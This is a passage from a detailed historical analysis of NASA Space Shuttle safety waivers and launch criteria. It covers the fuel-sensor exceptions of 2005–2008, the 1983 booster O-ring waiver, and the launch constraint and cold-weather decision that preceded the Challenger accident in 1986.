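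NASA knew why it had added the fourth sensor and had fixed that problem, so going back to three looked reasonable. Martinez and Welzyn write that NASA almost did so, and probably would have if managers had not been cautious after the loss of Columbia in 2003. They think nobody would then have investigated until several sensors had failed. All four circuits passed through one connector in the tank wall, and the stricter rule gave an early warning when that connector developed a fault. An engineer who had checked only the reason given in the 1980s for the rule would have missed this benefit.

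### From four sensors to three

In April 2005 two of the hydrogen circuits failed during a fuelling test for STS-114, the first mission after Columbia. Engineers replaced the electronics box and some wiring, and the next test went well. On 13 July a circuit failed again during the countdown, and NASA scrubbed the launch. Engineers spent nearly two weeks looking for the cause, but the fault appeared only when the tank was full of liquid hydrogen, and their attempt to recreate it on the pad did not include fuelling.

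Managers then agreed to launch with three working sensors under narrow conditions. Technicians swapped the wiring of sensors 2 and 4. If channel 2 failed again, the fault was probably in its part of the electronics box, and if channel 4 failed instead, the fault had probably moved with sensor 2. Managers considered either fault isolated and would allow a launch, but they would scrub for any other failure. Hale insisted that NASA had not changed the criterion and told reporters "It is a deviation", according to *Shuttle Discovery May Launch Even if Sensor Glitch Recurs*. Under NASA's 2024 definitions, the exception would be a waiver, because the criterion was already in force.

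The managers had at least set their conditions before the countdown. But the test was flawed because a bad contact in the shared connector could also make channel 2 or 4 fail, and the launch would still have gone ahead. All the sensors passed on 26 July and Discovery launched. Martinez and Welzyn think it may have flown with a faulty connector.

For STS-121 in July 2006, NASA approved a waiver before the first launch attempt. If one sensor failed to "wet", the team would scrub that attempt, but the team could launch on the second attempt if only the same sensor failed in the same way. *Waiver issued in event of ECO sensor failure* (Bergin, 2006) reports that NASA put the risk of losing the vehicle with one failed sensor, cause unknown, at better than 1 in 1,000. Propulsion engineers at the Johnson Space Center objected in writing. They estimated the same risk at about 1 in 1,000, compared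 with around 1 in a million if all four sensors worked or if engineers had found the fault and ruled out a shared cause.

The two sides roughly agreed on the risk of launching with three sensors. The waiver described that risk as remote, while the propulsion engineers compared it with the much smaller risk NASA could have by finding the fault first. They also argued that fuelling the tank again would not help unless it revealed the cause. They had the better argument, because an intermittent fault shared by the sensors could disappear on the second attempt and return in flight.

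None of the four cutoff sensors failed on STS-121. A fifth hydrogen sensor, which marked the tank's 5 percent level, failed all three times crews filled the tank. The launch rule did not cover this sensor, but its wires ran through the same connector as theirs. NASA, however, took the failure as support for its existing theory that sensors made around 1996 had loose internal joints. Technicians had replaced the four cutoff sensors before the mission, but not the fifth.

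In September 2006 a cutoff sensor failed as crews fuelled Atlantis for STS-115, about 15 minutes after liquid hydrogen reached the connector. The sensor was made in 2003, so a bad batch from 1996 could not easily explain the failure. NASA approved another exception for the next day, when all four sensors worked and Atlantis launched. On 16 November NASA made three working sensors the standing requirement for every launch, though it still did not know the cause.

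The technical case for the new rule soon weakened. NASA had justified it partly by the new equipment on Atlantis that monitored the sensor voltages. Engineers then discovered unexpected behaviour in the electronics box and removed the equipment before STS-117, though they installed it on Endeavour for the next mission. Late in 2007 they also found that a broken circuit could reconnect for a few milliseconds and read "dry". Two such readings could shut the engines down too early and possibly destroy the vehicle. NASA still kept the rule at three because no sensor had failed since STS-115, so it was relying on a short run of good launches.

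### Finding the fault

On 6 December 2007 two cutoff sensors failed at the same time while crews were fuelling Atlantis for STS-122. Even the relaxed rule required three working sensors, so NASA scrubbed the launch. A third sensor failed after crews had drained the tank.

Some managers now wanted to consider flying without the system. William McArthur, a safety manager and former astronaut, objected in an email that most people at Johnson had heard an instruction to "find rationale for flight", when he thought they should have been asking whether the risk was acceptable. The hydrogen sensors had never had to shut the engines down, but this did not convince him, and he asked whether any flight had come close.

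Hale replied that managers did not need unanimity and that it was time to discuss whether the Shuttle could fly without the sensors. NASA would first have to estimate how often the sensors would be needed. If the risk was similar to others it accepted, such as a roughly 1 in 300 chance of losing a Shuttle to orbital debris, NASA might accept this one too. Hale also suspected that the system had been unreliable for the whole Shuttle programme, and that crews had been flying with "a false sense of security". This was a reasonable case for a review, but McArthur was right that two days was too short for one.

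NASA made the rule stricter instead. Bergin reports that the Astronaut Office insisted on four working sensors for the next attempt, and Martinez and Welzyn add that the 5 percent sensor had to work as well. On 9 December one cutoff sensor failed and NASA scrubbed the launch again.

Engineers next fuelled the tank as a test. On 18 December they sent electrical pulses down the sensor wires and timed the reflections to measure the distance to each break. The breaks were at the connector in the tank wall. A laboratory at the Marshall Space Flight Center later chilled the connector with liquid hydrogen and reproduced the failure. Traces of contamination, possibly silicone oil, moisture or air, had frozen on the pins. As the parts cooled, the sockets shifted onto these non-conducting patches and broke the circuit.

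More than a year earlier, NASA had examined a connector from one of the failed tanks and found nothing obviously wrong, but only after technicians had unplugged it and taken it apart. When engineers looked at it again after STS-122, they saw cracks like those in the newly failed part. Martinez and Welzyn say the wish to keep the earlier tank for a future flight had limited the search, and that accepting a delay might have revealed the cause much sooner. Martinez worked in the Johnson branch that had opposed the 2006 waiver, so this is partly the view of the side that lost the argument, but the laboratory result supports it.

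Technicians fixed the problem by soldering the pins to the sockets, as engineers on the Centaur upper stage had done after similar trouble in the 1990s, and the sensors worked when STS-122 finally launched. In August 2008 NASA made an additional voltage check permanent and automatic down to T-31 seconds, and left the main rule at three working sensors. It had chosen the same number in November 2006, but by 2008 it knew what had caused the failures and had tested the repair.

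## The Shuttle's critical items list and the O-ring waiver of 1983

NASA granted exceptions for the fuel sensors one mission at a time until it changed the rule. For permanent weaknesses in the Shuttle's design, it used waivers that stayed in force from flight to flight. In March 1983 it granted one for the solid rocket booster joints, after tests showed that their backup seals might not work. A leak at one of those joints destroyed Challenger less than three years later.

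### How a part got onto the list

NASA used failure modes and effects analysis to find the Shuttle's weak points. The contractor for each part of the vehicle divided it into working units, listed the ways each unit could fail and worked out the worst result of each failure. If the worst result was the loss of the crew or vehicle, the item was Criticality 1. If a backup would have to fail too, it was Criticality 1R (R for "redundant"). Criticality 2 and 2R covered the loss of the mission, and everything else was Criticality 3.

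Under a requirement of 30 June 1977, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reprinted, every subsystem except the main structure, the heat shield and pressure vessels had to be at least "fail-safe". A fail-safe subsystem could suffer one failure and the crew could still end the mission successfully. Engineers also had to be able to check backups between flights and, as far as possible, during them. Parts that fell short went on the critical items list. Even a part with a backup could be listed, for example if one fault could disable both.

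NASA then had to redesign the part or approve a waiver. The written argument for a waiver, called the retention rationale, was based on the part's design, tests, inspections and record of failures. An entry from February 1982 covers the shock strut of the orbiter's main landing gear. The strut had no backup, and if it broke on landing, the vehicle would probably be lost. The rationale was that the strut could survive a landing at 207,000 pounds, descending at 9.6 feet per second, under the worst expected loads. It had also passed fatigue tests, and technicians inspected it between flights. The entry also lists the failure of a nut in drop tests and the change engineers made to its material. The waiver was reasonable because fitting a spare set of landing gear would have been impractical.

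### How the booster joint was meant to seal

Each booster's propellant came in four steel cases, which crews stacked at the launch site. At each joint, the lower rim of one case (the tang) fitted into a slot at the top of the case below (the clevis), and 177 steel pins held the two together. A narrow gap between the metal surfaces led from the burning propellant to the outside air. In its October 1986 report on the accident, a U.S. House committee put the temperature of the burning propellant at about 5,800 degrees Fahrenheit. Morton Thiokol, which built the motors, blocked the gap with heat-resistant putty and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other.

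At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the putty along the gap and compress the air in front of it. The air would then force the primary O-ring tightly into the space between the tang and the clevis. If the primary did not seal, gas would reach the secondary O-ring and press it into place in the same way.

Thiokol had calculated that the pressure would also push the metal surfaces together. In 1977 it tested this by filling a case with water and pressurizing it to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The surfaces bent apart instead, by as much as 0.052 inches according to one of its engineers. This movement, which became known as joint rotation, mattered most for the secondary O-ring, which had no gas pressure behind it while the primary was working. As the gap widened, the metal could stop squeezing the secondary, which might then not seal if the primary failed.

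Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disagreed. In October 1977 Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended redesigning the tang. Ray also wrote two memos that John Miller, the head of Marshall's solid motor branch, signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The second warned that the secondary O-ring could become "completely disengaged from its sealing surface". The commission found no reply to either. In February 1979 Ray took the data to two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one suggested a different type of seal. NASA later adopted larger O-rings and thicker shims (thin metal strips that tightened the fit) but kept the joint.

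The joint's design also made it hard to meet the requirement that engineers be able to check a backup. Technicians tested the seals by pumping gas into the space between the two O-rings. The U.S. House of Representatives committee explained that this pushed the secondary, or backup, O-ring into its working position but pushed the primary the wrong way. Technicians could therefore confirm before launch that the secondary was in position, though it might come loose in flight, but they could not confirm that the primary was.

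### From Criticality 1R to Criticality 1

NASA put the joint on the critical items list on 24 November 1980 as Criticality 1R, but the text of the entry contradicted that label. According to the entry, nobody could verify the secondary O-ring as a backup once the pressure passed about 40 percent of the expected maximum, and nobody knew whether it would seal if the primary failed after that. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the Shuttle programme by the time of the investigation, told the commission that this wording made the joint Criticality 1.

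Whether the secondary O-ring could act as a backup therefore depended on when the primary failed. Judson Lovingood, a manager at Marshall, testified that even in a badly fitting joint the secondary was a backup for roughly the first 170 milliseconds. It should hold if the primary failed within that time, but if hot gas burned through the primary later, the gap would already be open. For such a joint, the "R" was justified only for the first fraction of a second of a burn that lasted about two minutes.

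NASA had declined to test this directly. In May 1980 a committee reviewing the whole Shuttle before its first flight asked for a burst test with one O-ring removed, because one of the two rings had failed and leaked in an earlier test. NASA replied that its completed and current tests were sufficient. The committee's propulsion group accepted the motor's certification that September.

In 1982, new tests of O-rings at high pressure and of a lighter case finally convinced Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the secondary O-ring. On 17 December 1982 they changed the joint to Criticality 1. They wrote in the new entry that a leak could burn through the metal and burst the case, destroying the vehicle and killing the crew. The Shuttle had already flown five times under the old label. The new label was more accurate, but the joint stayed the same. Because it depended on one seal, it was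 not fail-safe and needed a waiver.

### The case for flying on one seal

Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the retention rationale on 1 December 1982. It relied heavily on the Titan III, an Air Force rocket whose joints had only one O-ring. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) lists the evidence. Engineers had successfully tested 1,076 Titan joints. None of the Shuttle's eight test motors or ten flight motors had failed, and no joint had leaked in eight ground firings and five missions.

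The Titan comparison was weaker than it looked. The insulation of neighbouring Titan cases fitted tightly together, so the O-ring was not meant to take most of the pressure. In the Shuttle joint, the O-ring was meant to take most of it, with only putty in front. Thiokol had also made the Shuttle's tang longer to fit in a second O-ring as a backup, but the longer tang bent more easily, which made the joint more prone to the movement that could disable the backup.

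The rationale did not discuss these differences. The National Research Council found that it also left out the burst test failure and the O-ring damage that had already occurred on the Titan and on the Shuttle's second flight. The Shuttle's own record could not make up for these omissions, because even if each motor had a one in ten chance of failing, 18 in a row would succeed about 15 percent of the time.

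McIntosh's document also undercut its own purpose, which was to justify flying on one seal. It concluded that the secondary O-ring would stay seated too, because the joint of the lighter case had opened by only 0.030 inches in a test. McIntosh told investigators he had hoped the data would restore the joint's 1R label, "but it didn't".

### The waiver of 28 March 1983

The waiver needed approval from the Shuttle programme office in Houston and then from NASA headquarters. Such changes normally went to the Program Requirements Control Board, where the programme manager and representatives of the affected organisations reviewed them. Glynn Lunney, the programme manager, did not convene the board. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Lunney had written agreement from some of the Houston organisations and approved the change after a telephone conversation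 with Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall. Representatives of the board still signed the document. L. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, gave final approval on 28 March 1983, a week before STS-6 launched.

Aldrich and Richard Kohrs, who had been involved in the review in Houston, told investigators that NASA approved the waiver so that STS-6 could fly. Weeks denied that the waiver and the flight were connected. The timing makes Aldrich and Kohrs's account more plausible. A board meeting might have revealed the unresolved disagreement between Ray and Thiokol over how far the joint opened.

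Weeks said the decision rested on the 1980 certification review, and that people in the programme considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had". But that review took place before the tests that led Marshall to drop the "R", so it could not show that one seal was enough.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, warns against reading such episodes as misconduct. She began studying the accident as a case of rule-breaking, but when she examined three of the most controversial decisions, she found that NASA staff had followed the agency's own rules. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, which summarises this work, gives the example of waivers, a formal procedure that members of the commission had mistaken for reckless disregard of requirements. If the 1983 waiver was also routine, that is more worrying than a breach would be, because enforcing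 the procedure more strictly would not have helped.

### Managers who still counted on two seals

After the waiver, several of the managers responsible still thought the joint usually had a working backup. Lunney, Lovingood, Mulloy and George Hardy, another senior Marshall manager, all believed the secondary O-ring would fail to seal only if the parts of a joint fit together unusually badly. When the commission's chairman suggested that this contradicted the new label, Lunney replied that removing the "R" meant only that the joint did not have a backup "under all circumstances".

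This position was coherent, since NASA assigned the labels according to the worst case. But neither the critical items list nor the waiver explained it. The entry said only that the gap might open too far "in some cases", without saying how often. The managers' view also depended on measurements that Ray and Miller disputed. The two sides eventually agreed to send the question to a "referee" for testing, but the tests were unfinished when Challenger was lost. In 1982 and 1983 the analysis covered only the shape of the metal parts, and nobody considered whether a cold O-ring would be too stiff to follow the metal as it moved.

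The commission found several documents at Thiokol and Marshall that still described the joint as Criticality 1R long after the change. Some Thiokol staff said they had not known about the change, although the company had received copies of it and its manager at Marshall had signed it. In early 1984, after a flight had damaged two O-rings, Thiokol again told Marshall that the secondary O-ring was an adequate backup.

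The label affected how engineers judged that damage. A burn on the primary seal was a direct threat to the crew if the joint had only one dependable seal, but easier to accept if it had two. NASA had made the official description stricter, but people who believed in the backup could keep working to the old description without asking permission.

### Thousands of critical items

The joint was one of 2,369 Criticality 1 and 1R items on the Shuttle at the time of the accident. NASA then reviewed the whole vehicle and by November 1987 estimated the number at 4,686. Much of the increase came from new counting rules. For example, the count for the main engines' pumps and turbines rose from 8 to 67 when analysts counted individual components separately. The Shuttle was becoming safer as the list grew, so the length of the list was a poor measure of danger.

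The National Research Council was more concerned about how NASA approved the waivers. The engineers responsible for a design usually wrote the rationale for keeping it, and the committee found no consistent criteria for accepting or rejecting their arguments. At the meetings it observed, an item seemed to pass if nobody asked for more work on it. Missing evidence could even help an item pass. The joint's rationale left out existing data on temperature and so implied that there was no sign of a problem.

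NASA had safety specialists who analysed hazards across whole systems. The official procedure required them to weigh the engineers' rationale alongside other evidence, but in most of the cases the committee reviewed, they had simply copied the rationale into their own reports. Their analysis had little or no effect on the waiver decision.

Managers also gave every Criticality 1 and 1R item equal attention because all of them could be catastrophic. The committee thought this was dangerous because it left less time for the most likely failures. It cited nuclear power, where a risk analysis may identify several million sequences of events that could melt a reactor core, but five to ten of them account for 90 percent of the risk. Before the Challenger accident, 56 Criticality 1 failures had occurred on orbiters in flight without causing the predicted disaster. That record supports ranking the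 items, but it does not show which ones NASA could safely ignore.

The committee recommended an independent evaluation of each rationale, objective criteria for waivers, and a ranking that accounted for how likely each failure was. It was also troubled that NASA waived an average of two launch commit criteria per launch. It wanted NASA to prohibit waivers of most criteria and to specify in advance who could waive the others and when.

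### What the defence of waivers covers

Nobody could have built a Shuttle without single-point failures, parts whose failure alone can destroy the vehicle. A member of the board investigating the February 2003 loss of Columbia told TIME that many waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some.

This defence works for the landing gear strut, but it is much weaker for the booster joint, because Ray had proposed a redesign in 1977, before the Shuttle flew. The National Research Council found that NASA generally used retention rationales to justify existing designs and made little effort to find ways to remove the hazards.

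NASA redesigned the booster's joints after Challenger. Thiokol's *Critical Items List* (2002) has an entry for the joint between the case and the nozzle, which is a different joint from the one that failed. The entry gives a much more thorough rationale, listing ten possible causes of a leak and matching design features, tests and inspections to each. It reports that the redesign keeps the gap from opening by more than 0.004 inches, and it covers how the O-rings behave at different temperatures. It again uses the label 1R, this time claiming that no single credible cause could disable both seals. However, it only refers readers to a database for the record of past failures.

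### Waivers nobody had reviewed

Information in that database was hard to find, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reported that only the most expert users could use its section on waivers effectively. By then the critical items list had 5,396 entries, of which 4,222 were Criticality 1 or 1R, and 3,233 of those had waivers. NASA had left more than 36 percent of those waivers (over 1,160) unreviewed for ten years.

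A waiver may still be sound after ten years if the part and the evidence have not changed, but nobody can know that without a review. The rationale for the booster joint waiver quickly went out of date, and NASA did not update it with any of the O-ring damage that occurred after December 1982.

An independent team that investigated the Shuttle programme after the engine leak on STS-93 in 1999 had already warned that the number of waivers and the way NASA approved them made the accepted risks "invisible" to managers. After the loss of Columbia, NASA spent two years checking every waiver of a Shuttle requirement, including those for less critical parts. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reported that NASA reduced the total from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Many of the discarded waivers were for parts that no longer flew or that engineers had since redesigned, and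 others were duplicates. Most of the reduction therefore came from clearing out old paperwork, but this made the remaining risks easier to see.

The Columbia board also recommended that an independent engineering authority take responsibility for all technical requirements and any waivers of them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying in 2003. Under that arrangement, Lunney would have had to persuade engineers outside the Shuttle programme that one seal was enough for STS-6.

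## The Challenger launch constraint and its six waivers

The 1983 waiver allowed the Shuttle to fly with booster joints that each depended on one O-ring. Over the next three years hot gas repeatedly damaged those O-rings, and the managers in charge of the booster came to accept the damage. In July 1985 one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint because of the damage, which should have grounded the Shuttle until engineers solved the problem or showed that it would not recur. Mulloy waived the constraint for the next six flights, and the seventh was Challenger's last mission, 51-L.

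### From no damage to 0.171 inches

Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. On the Shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring that was a little over a quarter of an inch thick. The damage was in a field joint, the type that crews assembled at the launch site and that later failed on Challenger. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody reported the damage at the headquarters readiness review for the next flight. Marshall didn't enter it in its problem-tracking system either.

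After flight 41-B came back with two burned O-rings in February 1984, managers adopted a limit on O-ring erosion. Thiokol's engineers thought that gas was coming through small holes in the putty and hitting the O-ring as a narrow jet. The jet would stop once gas had filled the space in front of the seal, so they calculated that it could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing still held three times the motor's pressure. Marshall concluded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches".

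The margin between those two figures was about 5 percent. Mulloy later told the commission that the margin was wide, because a seal could lose 0.125 inches and still work, and the worst damage in a field joint had been 0.053 inches. Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, pointed out that the readiness reviews relied on 0.090 and 0.095. Keel's comparison was fairer, because a limit has to cover the worst predicted case, not only the worst so far.

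NASA's leak test probably made the damage more frequent. The test needed high pressure because the putty could hide a leaking O-ring at low pressure, but high-pressure gas could blow holes in the putty. Only one of the first nine flights, tested at 50 or 100 pounds per square inch (psi), had damage in a field joint. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 psi in early 1984, more than half of flights did. Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell testified that they had known about this effect. Accepting it was defensible because an undetected leak could be fatal, but it meant that the test was causing some of the damage they had to explain.

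The way managers described the damage to headquarters changed as well. The table follows the commission's flight-by-flight account.

| Flight | Deepest burn | What headquarters heard at a later readiness review |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches | Nothing |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 0.040 | Erosion was "acceptable" |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 0.046, with the first soot past a primary O-ring | Erosion was "allowable" |
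| 51-C, January 1985 | 0.038, with soot past O-rings in four joints | An "acceptable risk" |
| 51-D, April 1985 | 0.068 | Nothing |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171, and 0.032 on the secondary O-ring | Problem "closed" |
| 51-I, August 1985 | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | 0.039 | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
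| 61-C, January 1986 | 0.011 | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

The damage on 51-B was in a nozzle joint, where the nozzle attaches to the motor. When Thiokol took the joint apart on 25 June 1985, it found that the primary O-ring had never sealed and that the secondary had stopped the gas but was burned. The supposed maximum erosion of 0.090 inches applied only if the primary sealed. Because it hadn't, gas kept flowing past it into the space behind and burned away almost twice that much of the O-ring.

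Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints too. Mulloy replied that the nozzle joint had passed its leak test at only 100 psi, so the putty had probably hidden a bad O-ring, and that a 200 psi test would prevent this. But 51-G had already flown with nozzle joints tested at 200 psi, and gas had got past the primary O-rings in both. Engineers had not yet taken those joints apart when they found the 51-B damage. The commission found no readiness review, then or later, that mentioned the 51-G joints.

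### A constraint that one manager could lift

The launch constraint dates from 10 July 1985, eight days after headquarters heard that the 51-B problem was closed. It was based on a Marshall memo of September 1980. Under that memo, an open problem affecting a critical item would block launches until engineers had resolved it, or until there was enough evidence, such as a different configuration, to conclude that it "will not occur on the flight vehicle".

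Mulloy told the commission that a launch constraint meant "we have to address the observations" at the flight readiness review. When the chairman, William Rogers, asked whether "address" meant "think about it", Mulloy said it meant presenting data. Managers had to show that the latest damage was within their experience base (the range of damage that earlier flights and tests had survived) and that their previous analysis was still valid.

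The memo required someone to argue that the next flight would not have the problem, but Mulloy applied a much weaker standard, under which he only needed to argue that the flight would survive it. He told the commission that flights had gone ahead with an "acknowledged chance" of a recurrence. The higher leak-test pressure gives him a partial defence, because it was a real change meant to keep faulty O-rings from flying. But he did not reconsider when gas got past nozzle O-rings again on 61-B and 61-C.

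The six waivers were for flights 51-F, 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C. Mulloy had imposed the constraint and also had the authority to lift it. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to Level II, but the commission found that Arnold Aldrich, who ran that level, knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Jesse Moore, who chaired the Level I review, didn't know either. Thiokol's witnesses also said they hadn't known of the constraint, although the company's letters cited the record that contained it.

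The tracking record for the nozzle joint listed the launch constraint, while the record for the field joint listed "none". Under the 1980 memo, this difference should not have mattered for Challenger, because an unresolved problem in either joint would have grounded the whole vehicle.

In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems while its own engineers were still working on a solution. Russell testified that Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more. When Rogers asked why Thiokol would close this one, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request, but that the staff who ran the tracking system entered the closure by mistake. As a result, nobody flagged the constraint before 51-L, and Challenger flew without a seventh waiver.

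At the Level I review on 15 January 1986, Mulloy reported "No Major Problems or Issues". The commission found no mention of O-rings in the several inches of paper from the 51-L readiness reviews. This was partly because the reviews concentrated on what had changed since earlier flights, so "repeated anomalies tend to lose significance", according to NASA's own pre-launch investigation, which the commission published. The booster project had also not classed the O-ring erosion as an in-flight anomaly, which Aldrich said kept it out of the system NASA used to track such problems from flight to flight.

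### Evidence about cold

Flight 51-C launched in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest of any launch until then. In one field joint, soot had blackened the grease behind the primary O-ring along a 110-degree arc of the joint. Thiokol told Marshall that the low temperature had made this more likely. Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to one of Marshall's reviews, but by the time it reached Level I it was a single page that didn't mention temperature.

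Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back. Its engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and moved the plates apart at about the speed of an opening joint. At 100°F the O-ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

In an August 1985 letter to Marshall, Russell compared these results with the timing of a real ignition. The secondary O-ring's chances of sealing fell after the first 170 milliseconds and were slight after 330. A delay of 2.4 seconds would be far too long, so the tests cast doubt on the secondary seal even on a mild Florida day. They were weaker evidence about the primary O-ring, because the experiment left out the gas pressure that normally pushes it into place. Mulloy later cited two tests in which a pressurised O-ring had sealed at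 30°F, but these used a test fixture, not a real joint.

### The teleconference of 27 January

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, called the company's engineers together, and they agreed that this was far below any temperature they had tested. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked for a teleconference with NASA.

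On the first call, at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested warning Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, explained that a cold O-ring would be harder and would move into place more slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

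Mulloy and his Marshall colleague George Hardy disagreed with the recommendation. Hardy said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past the O-rings on 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot on 51-C had been blacker and had covered a larger area, but he could not quantify the effect of cold. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch commit criterion the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said that if NASA adopted it, the Shuttle might not fly until April.

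Mulloy had a point about the 53°F limit, which Thiokol had chosen because it was the lowest temperature at which the Shuttle had flown. No test had shown that the joint was safe just above that temperature and unsafe just below. But this did not make a launch at 26°F any safer. Mulloy had also accepted eroded O-rings because the damage was within the experience base, yet he wanted stronger evidence when Thiokol's engineers used the experience base as a reason not to launch.

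Some of that evidence was already in the flight records. The managers compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, whose temperatures were spread fairly evenly between 53 and 75°F. The commission also included the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had damage in their field joints, as did all four colder flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. That calculation leaves out STS-4, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. It also slightly overstates the evidence for a temperature effect, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data.

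At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately but took half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said the company had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the primary O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far. They also reasoned that the secondary O-ring would be in position if the primary failed, although NASA had formally stopped relying on that backup three years earlier.

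Lund explained the change of position to the commission by saying, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Until then, Thiokol had always had to prove that it was ready. Fourteen months later, the weather team for Atlas-Centaur 67 made the same reversal when it treated a lack of data as permission to launch.

When the call resumed, Joseph Kilminster of Thiokol read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and Marshall took the silence that followed as agreement. Boisjoly and Thompson still disagreed, but their managers had not asked for their views on the final version.

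Witnesses disagreed about whether NASA had applied pressure. Hardy said the discussion was much like others before a flight, and Reinartz told the commission it had been thorough, professional and open. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony supports this, because a customer can pressure a supplier without giving an order.

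At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich to say that rough seas were driving the booster recovery ships back towards shore. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy maintained afterwards that he did not need to, because no launch commit criterion had been violated and no waiver was required.

### Ice and the limits that existed

Mulloy was right that no launch criterion covered joint temperature. During the call, McDonald argued that the motor was qualified only between 40 and 90°F, so flying any part of it outside that range must break a criterion. Mulloy replied that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this reading asinine, because that much propellant would stay warm for hours in almost any weather, even as the joints froze.

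The next morning the ice team's infrared thermometer read about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one, where the joint would fail. The team did not report the readings because no limit applied to them. Its leader, Charles Stevenson, told the commission that the ice and frost redlines concerned the external tank.

NASA waived one temperature limit during the countdown. The warm gas supply could not keep the nose cone of the external tank warm enough, and the temperature there fell to 10°F. NASA's investigators found that this was unrelated to the accident. The Space Review argues that, contrary to popular belief, NASA neither waived nor violated the Shuttle's temperature limits to launch Challenger. This is correct for the booster joints, but only because nobody had set a temperature limit for them.

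Ice on the launch pad was a separate worry. Crews had left water trickling through the pad's pipes to keep them from bursting, and wind had spread the water over the tower, where it froze. The ice team inspected the pad three times and cleared what it could. At a 9 a.m. meeting, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said it could not assure NASA that flying was safe, because it could not predict where the ice would go. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter. Aldrich took Rockwell's statement as a reservation rather than an objection and decided to proceed.

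The commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but criticised NASA for seeming to want proof that a launch was unsafe. Film of the launch showed that the ice had travelled further towards the vehicle than the engineers had predicted, and that some had struck the left booster. The ice missed the orbiter partly because it broke loose later than they had expected.

Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. The commission put the air temperature at 36°F and estimated that the O-rings were at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The right booster's joint leaked, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven crew members. The ban on waiving the Shuttle's weather rules came after the accident. An Air Force forecaster said in the Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Launch at the Mercy of Weather Report* that launch teams had treated the rules as guidelines until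 then.

### What 24 successful flights prove

Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights supports only a weak conclusion. If every flight has the same chance *p* of being lost and the flights are independent, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which is 5 percent when *p* is 11.7 percent. So, with 95 percent confidence, 24 successes rule out only loss rates above about 12 percent per flight. If the true rate had been 1 in 25, NASA would still have had a 38 percent chance of reaching its 25th launch without an accident.

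Counting joints instead of flights doesn't lower the upper limit on the failure rate per flight. The 24 flights had 144 field joints, and 144 successes show that fewer than about 2 percent of joints fail. But each flight has six field joints, so the upper limit for a flight is still about 12 percent.

The assumption of equal risk was also false for 51-L. Only four earlier flights had launched with O-rings at 63°F or below, and four successes rule out only a loss rate above 53 percent. No flight had tested the joints near freezing.

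A count of successes also leaves out the burned O-rings, which were the most useful evidence the flights had produced. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each survival becomes a reason to lower the standard for the next flight. Past flights can still be good evidence if engineers understand what causes the damage and conditions for the new flight are similar. In January 1986 the engineers were still investigating the cause, and the weather was much colder than on earlier flights.

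### Failed communication or a changing standard

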